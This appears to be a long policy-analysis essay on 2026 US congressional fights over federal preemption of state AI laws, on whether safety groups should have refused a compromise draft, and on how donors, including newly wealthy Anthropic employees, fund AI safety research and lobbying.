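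Leicht told Transformer that a movement campaigning on every AI issue could end up dropping extinction risk from the laws it helped pass. He thought safety advocates' best assets were their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. The June draft shows how extinction risk could be dropped, because it was mostly about catastrophic risk but the loudest arguments against it were about children and civil rights. McCoy answers that Congress will write the law for whichever organised groups turn up, so safety advocates who stay out of alliances will get nothing.

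Some of Leicht's own reasoning supports the coalition. He took seriously the counterargument that Democrats will probably lead on technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. Endorsing the draft would have put a safety group at odds with most of its allies over a text that neither party's leaders supported.

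### Better terms by November

On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in its place, the FRONTIER Act. Its ban covers only new state duties on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about risks, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill expressly exempts protections for minors, laws that apply to everyone, and rules for the people and companies that use AI.

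After Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, Trahan went further. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. This was close to what Carson had asked for in June, when he complained of a ceiling on state protections. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

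| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban | Nearly all laws regulating AI |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline | Only laws less protective than the federal bill |

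The groups that refused in June predicted that the terms would improve, and the terms on state laws did improve twice. It is less clear how much the refusal contributed. The sponsors had published a draft intending to change it, and Bullock, who wanted a deal, also urged them to narrow the ban. The petition, the unions and the state lawmakers probably all made a broad ban look hopeless. The November change came 16 days after an election that moved Trahan's party from the minority to the majority, a result that ARI's advertisements did not cause.

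Trahan's conduct also bears on Leicht's fear that punishing compromise would drive members away from the subject. The advertisements did not drive Trahan away, since she introduced another bill with the same Republican partner within two months. But she had already put her name to the idea, and Leicht was thinking of members who had not. A better test would be how many of those members sponsor the new bill, especially Republicans and moderate Democrats.

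### Whether refusing was right

A calculation with invented numbers helps to separate the possible reasons for refusing. Suppose the June draft was worth 1 unit if it became law, and a later law would be worth 1.5 units and has an even chance of passing. Waiting is then worth 0.75 units. If the draft had a 10 percent chance of passing with the safety groups' support, and a failed attempt would not have affected the later law, supporting it was worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.775 units. On these numbers, refusing was a very small mistake.

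The answer changes if refusing also affects what happens later. If refusing raised the later law's chance from 50 to 55 percent by forcing better terms, waiting was worth 0.825 and refusing was right. If it scared off enough lawmakers to lower that chance to 45 percent, waiting was worth 0.675 and refusing was clearly wrong. The draft was so unlikely to pass that its merits mattered less than refusing's effect on the next bill, which Leicht also saw as the point of disagreement. If, as Bullock thinks, the draft would have done more harm than good, groups were right to oppose that text whatever came later, although they could have offered to negotiate at the same time.

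The draft also had very little time to pass, since this Congress ends in early January 2027, seven months after its release. A bill introduced in the new Congress could pass in July at the earliest, on Green-Lowe's calendar. So if a deal had somehow succeeded in December 2026, refusing it would have delayed legislation by at least seven months. That is a short delay in exchange for better terms, unless AI becomes dangerous very soon.

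Waiting was safe only if states could keep their laws and add to them in the meantime, and they have had mixed success. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections. But in Utah, Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to it. Colorado, facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May. Federal officials can therefore weaken state regulation without an act of Congress, and a group that refuses a federal law to protect state laws may lose some of them anyway.

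Bullock pointed to another problem with having no federal law. On 12 June, eight days after the draft came out, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Officials had no established procedure for such a decision, and Anthropic had no clear way to contest it. Bullock expected more improvised decisions like this until Congress passed a law. Each further year of delay prolongs the problem, although the draft could not have prevented the June decision and its audits might not have begun until late 2027.

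The groups were also right to expect a friendlier Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will need the votes of four Republican senators to end debate. If President Trump vetoes it, an override will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan interest in AI rules but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

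The better terms may make those Republican votes harder to win. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override of state laws, and technology companies wanted an override to avoid following different rules in different states. A federal floor leaves California and New York free to set stricter rules, so it gives the companies much less. The trade association CCIA, which speaks for many of them, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

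Whether the coalition can accept an offer is also uncertain. The July bill protected state laws for children, which removed one of the main complaints about the draft, and the November outline would protect stronger state laws of every kind. If ARI, the unions and the child-safety groups support the final text, Leicht will have been wrong to think they could only block legislation. But Shuler said in June that the AFL-CIO opposed any preemption of states' power over AI development, and even a federal minimum standard overrides weaker state laws.

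Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in its last weeks, the bill will expire in January and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If Republicans then insist on limiting what states can do, the safety groups will face the same choice they faced in June, but with more allies in Congress and less time.

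## How donors decide when to give and to whom

A safety group that turns down one bill in the hope of a better one needs donors who will keep funding it while it waits. Donors face a similar choice, since they can pay for lobbying this year, fund work to build influence that may be useful later, or keep their money.

### A $30 million seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gained a seat on the board of OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, by granting it $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took the seat. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from the research the grant would fund.

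Open Philanthropy put influence first. It found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred being close to an important AI developer, whatever happened, to backing one line of research. It thought that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and for analysis of future policy problems. According to OpenAI, he was one of its four directors by early 2018.

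Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

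People still disagree about whether OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's grant. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the decision with Karnofsky was sure that OpenAI would have got started anyway. Without the grant, he thought, it would probably have had to raise its next funds sooner. Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1 percent chance each time of a result that impresses investors. Another 30 draws would raise the chance of success by about ten percentage points for an organisation that can already afford 100, but by almost nothing for one that can afford 1,000.

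OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, which would put the organisation in the richer position. But OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Those figures put it much closer to 100 draws, and the grant may have done more to speed up AI than its defenders believe.

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant partly by whether it made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but named no decision that Karnofsky had changed. The commenter added that it is hard to prove what any one director achieves.

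### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues had left the company to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, joined the board the same year. The published terms of the grant gave Karnofsky a seat but did not mention a right to choose his successor. So by 2023 Open Philanthropy had a former employee on the board but no representative.

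On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within a week, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

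The directors may not have been using their power for safety. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. If so, the two explanations overlap, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust the chief executive.

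Four directors had enough votes to remove Altman, but they could not make the staff and investors accept the decision, and they had done little to win them over beforehand. The safety-minded directors used their influence once and lost their seats, so r, the share of influence that survives use, was close to zero inside OpenAI. Only part of the lost influence came from the $30 million grant, because Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier and nobody knows whether Toner would have joined it without the grant.

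### The search for policies worth funding

Open Philanthropy funded access and expertise before lobbying, partly because it was unsure which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI policy grants, said in 2021 that the hard part was finding "intermediate goals", changes that people could work towards now and that would clearly improve the chances of advanced AI going well. Strict American rules, for example, might make AI safer or give the lead to countries with lower standards. A funder that can't tell which is more likely has good reason to fund research and training first, as Carrick Flynn had argued in 2017.

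In April 2023 Muehlhauser published twelve tentative ideas for US policy, including licences for the most advanced models, tracking of powerful chips, safety tests done partly by independent auditors, and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was soon asking Congress for much the same policies, but Open Philanthropy later declined to fund it. A funder can like a policy and still doubt a particular group or draft bill. But after April 2023, uncertainty about which policies to ask for was a weaker explanation for why the foundation gave so little to lobbying.

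The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has become more willing to spend soon. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly "because we want to spend faster" (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). He did not expect it to dominate the field and saw plenty of room for other organisations. But faster giving will not change the balance between research and lobbying if the foundation keeps choosing the same kinds of recipient.

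### Charities and lobbying groups

During 2025 and 2026, several people who follow AI safety funding urged private donors to move money from research charities, which are 501(c)(3)s, to groups free to lobby, which are mostly 501(c)(4)s. One of them counted three grants for policy work among the 158 AI grants on Coefficient Giving's public list for 2025. All three went to charities or to projects run under a charity.

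The count of three was too low because it came from a search for the word "policy". A reader added five organisations with grants over $1 million each, including GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That makes eight grants out of 158, or about 5 percent, and there may have been more, since the list showed only "featured" grants. The narrower complaint is better supported, because the five additions are apparently charities too. The best-known exception is the $3 million that the foundation gave Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024, and it isn't clear whether that support continued.

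The same writer compared the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 from the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). That ratio of more than 300 to 1 exaggerates the gap in political effort. CAIP, a small organisation, had a budget of about $1.6 million a year, so $310,000 must be a narrow measure, such as officially reported lobbying costs, that leaves out most of what such groups spend on drafting, publicity and staff. The comparison also omits the $80 million that Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), had raised by the summer of 2026.

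The industry's side of the comparison is also imprecise. The writer supported the comparison with the $36 million that eight technology companies spent on lobbying in the first half of 2025, but those companies also lobby about taxes, copyright and competition law. The industry far outspends safety groups on lobbying, though probably by much less than 300 to 1 if both sides are measured the same way.

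Tax explains some of the preference for charities. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. Under the rules that began in 2026, the first 0.5 percent of income given away, here $25,000, is not deductible. Deducting the other $975,000 saves at most 35 percent in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group are not deductible, so for the same personal cost the group gets about $659,000 while a charity gets $1 million. A dollar of lobbying therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of charity to be the better choice. The difference can vanish for small gifts, as when someone with an income of $3 million gives $15,000 and gets no deduction either way.

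Tax does not seem to be the main obstacle, because charities that campaign find it harder to raise money than charities that do research, according to a donor who commented on the 2026 figures. He named Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Both are charities and both were short of money. He thought that most large funders avoid campaigns about extinction.

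Large funders have reputations to protect. By one 2025 account, Coefficient Giving had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. A foundation that wants both parties to trust its research may not want to pay for attacks on particular companies or politicians. Private donors risk less by making a controversial gift, so they have good reason not to copy a foundation's choices.

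Lobbying is also hard to assess. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the harms this movement fears lie in the future, so donors get little feedback on which strategies work. This is also true of research, but a researcher can show donors a finished paper, whereas CAIP would not name the three offices that had accepted its changes to their bills. The donor who commented in 2026 preferred ControlAI to other lobbying groups partly because it writes so much about what it does. Donors who judge by published evidence will therefore favour open campaigners over discreet ones, even when the discreet ones achieve more.

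### One private donor's reasoning

In November 2024 a private donor published an unusually detailed account of how he chose where to donate. He had previously supported animal welfare and research into which causes matter most, and he admitted that he found extinction risk an unpleasant cause to support. He now thought it should take priority, and he was 80 percent confident that policy work was more promising than technical research on AI safety.

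He compared a donation to a vote, which matters only if the result would otherwise be a narrow loss. He guessed that solving the alignment problem would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion, so research looked hopeless. But he was very unsure of both figures, and the value of a donation depends heavily on how unsure he should be.

Suppose his uncertainty about the ratio of cost to spending follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 100 to 1. If the standard deviation is a factor of about 3, another $1 million has a one in nine million chance of making the difference. If it is a factor of about 30, the chance is one in 21,000, about 400 times higher, even though his best guess is still 100 to 1.

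The donor estimated that policy work did about three times as much good per dollar as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised that ratio to more than a thousand, while assuming a 50% chance that researchers would succeed without government help made research the better choice. He called his numbers made up and said he had settled on policy before building the model. The model is more useful for understanding his view than for persuading others to share it.

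He also explicitly chose advocacy-first over power-first, preferring groups that argue loudly for safety laws now to groups that cultivate contacts for later. He thought many people who see a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within five years treat it as zero and act as if there were no hurry. He would accept crude and expensive rules if taking time to write better ones raised the risk of extinction by even one percentage point.

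He acknowledged that bad policy work can backfire, but he trusted his judgement partly because polls had shown that the public was more receptive to talk of extinction than cautious organisations expected. The polls are weaker support than he thought, because people can accept a warning about extinction when a pollster reads it to them and still rank extinction last among their worries about AI, as they did in the poll that Transformer later cited.

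Donors who shared his views in 2026 had some trouble acting on them. ControlAI accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more. Two smaller Washington groups, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project, were still looking for money in 2025, while the Future of Life Institute had a very large gift and seemed to need no more. One donor adviser estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees did about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. There is some reason to doubt that estimate, because money seems to have decided few of the midterm races. A well-chosen gift in an early primary could still do a lot of good.

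### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* cites an estimate that about 5,300 founders and employees together hold $433 billion. Excluding the seven founders, the average holding is more than $50 million, enough to run an organisation like CAIP for about thirty years. Many employees hold far less than the average, and most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

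According to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charity. Anthropic will match each share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer employees, which could add another $53 billion. It has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $80 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. Separately, the founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the opening price.

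| Money | Approximate value | Whether it can pay for politics |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Charities may lobby a little and may not support candidates |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | The same limits, if they go to charities |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Depends on the recipients they choose |
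| Founders' other shares | $28 billion | Yes |

Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* describes the rule for the Public Benefit Fund. Because of that rule and the limits on charities, most of the new money can't pay for much lobbying, so the gap between research and lobbying groups could well grow. The money may not go to AI policy at all, since effective altruists also care about global health and animal welfare. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty charities, to $1 billion.

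The matching gifts also weaken the case for preferring a 501(c)(4), because corporate matching schemes seldom cover such groups. If Anthropic's doesn't, a long-serving employee who gives $500,000 of shares to a charity brings it $2 million including the match. For about the same personal cost, ignoring capital gains tax, that employee could give a lobbying group roughly $334,000. A charity with a $2 million budget can choose the spending test and spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. That is about three quarters of what the 501(c)(4) could spend, and it leaves $1.75 million for research and briefings. The limits on elections and public appeals would still apply, but for ordinary meetings with congressional staff, a matched donor's best choice may be a charity that uses its lobbying allowance.

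### Attacks before the money arrived

Opponents reacted before Anthropic's employees had sold their shares. In the week of the IPO, the New York Post quoted a technology source who expected it to create "200 George Soroses", after the financier who has given billions to progressive causes. Freedom Bunker's *Republicans Fear Anthropic’s IPO Will Create ‘200 George Soroses’* (2026) relayed that remark and another from an unnamed Trump administration official, who called the people about to get rich some of the most evil in the country. One Republican strategist told the Post that he wasn't worried.

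*Anthropic's historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026) cites an analysis by the conservative Bull Moose Project, which found that 99.8 percent of political donations by Anthropic's board, founders and employees had gone to Democrats. That helps to explain the alarm, even though the company's own political committee gives to both parties and Public First has backed Republicans. But Moynihan treats the founders' charitable pledge as campaign money. The $28 billion they have not pledged is a better measure of what they could spend on politics. That is enough to worry an opponent, since less than 2 percent of it would match the $446 million that Musk, the biggest donor of the midterms, spent helping Republicans.

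Other critics targeted Anthropic's network. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, objected that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in large newsrooms. The Dossier, in *Anthropic's IPO Will Make Its Effective Altruist-Aligned Founders Worth Hundreds of Billions*, pointed to Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei and to Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to the Public First super PAC. Open Philanthropy had disclosed Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's engagement in 2017, on the page explaining its OpenAI grant, but critics still use the connection.

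The left attacked too. Igor Volsky of the campaign Tax the Greedy Billionaires warned that AI money would mean "billions more to shape the rules", according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning*. He supports both AI regulation and a wealth tax, so the safety groups may lose some natural allies if they become known for relying on AI fortunes.

Richard Ngo's theory fits this case better than it fit OpenAI's subpoenas, because much of this hostility was about what the new donors might do with their money. But Anthropic had already lobbied for chip export controls and given $40 million to Public First Action, and David Sacks was calling the network around Anthropic "committed leftists" as early as May 2025, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. Some of the attacks would therefore have come without any share sale, and employees probably won't avoid much suspicion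 by staying out of politics for a few years.

### Preparing for the money or holding it back

Leicht called for many separate safety groups with these new donors in mind. He wrote that if donors found only the few groups that exist now, they might overfund those or give nothing. Some donors want to nationalise the AI companies, some trust the companies to act responsibly, and others care mainly about jobs, so a few similar groups can't represent them all.

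Leicht advised future donors to announce early what they would pay for, so that people could start building it. He suggested that a few like-minded donors list their top five priorities and show the list to friends who know politics. Foundations that already have money could find people to lead new groups, pay the groups' first costs, and test messages with voters. A new group needs time before it can spend a large gift well, because people in Washington distrust newcomers with a lot of cash and no record. Leicht also warned that the experienced political staff these groups need will not take tactical orders from donors.

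But a group that hires staff because of an engineer's pledge is relying on one company's share price, and the movement has already seen Bankman-Fried's promised money disappear. Coefficient Giving is the foundation best placed to start new groups, but critics already attack its ties to Anthropic. A conservative AI safety group started with Coefficient Giving's money might struggle to convince Republicans that it was independent.

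New donors have sensible reasons to hold back. Few of them know politics, and Leicht himself expects opportunists to seek them out. Anthropic shares may also be useful to hold while donors decide, because they will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when a worried donor would most want money. But strict regulation could lower their value, and an employee who waits keeps a financial interest in the company that the audits, or a pause, would restrict.

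Donors who put their shares in a donor-advised fund get the tax deduction immediately but face no legal deadline for choosing charities, so they can easily keep delaying. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects people who see AI as both dangerous and promising to give more urgently. Anthropic itself expressed urgency when it announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, writing that "the window to get policy right is closing".

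The money expected from Anthropic's employees gives established donors a reason to give sooner. If results rise with the square root of the field's total spending, and spending quadruples once those employees can sell their shares, an extra dollar will then achieve half as much as it does today. A foundation that waits would therefore have to double its money to achieve as much as it could by giving now. This calculation leaves out the possibility that better organisations will exist by then, but someone would have to fund those organisations first.

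The new Congress also meets months before most Anthropic employees can sell their shares. Lobbying for any bill introduced in January would therefore have to start with money that established donors already have.
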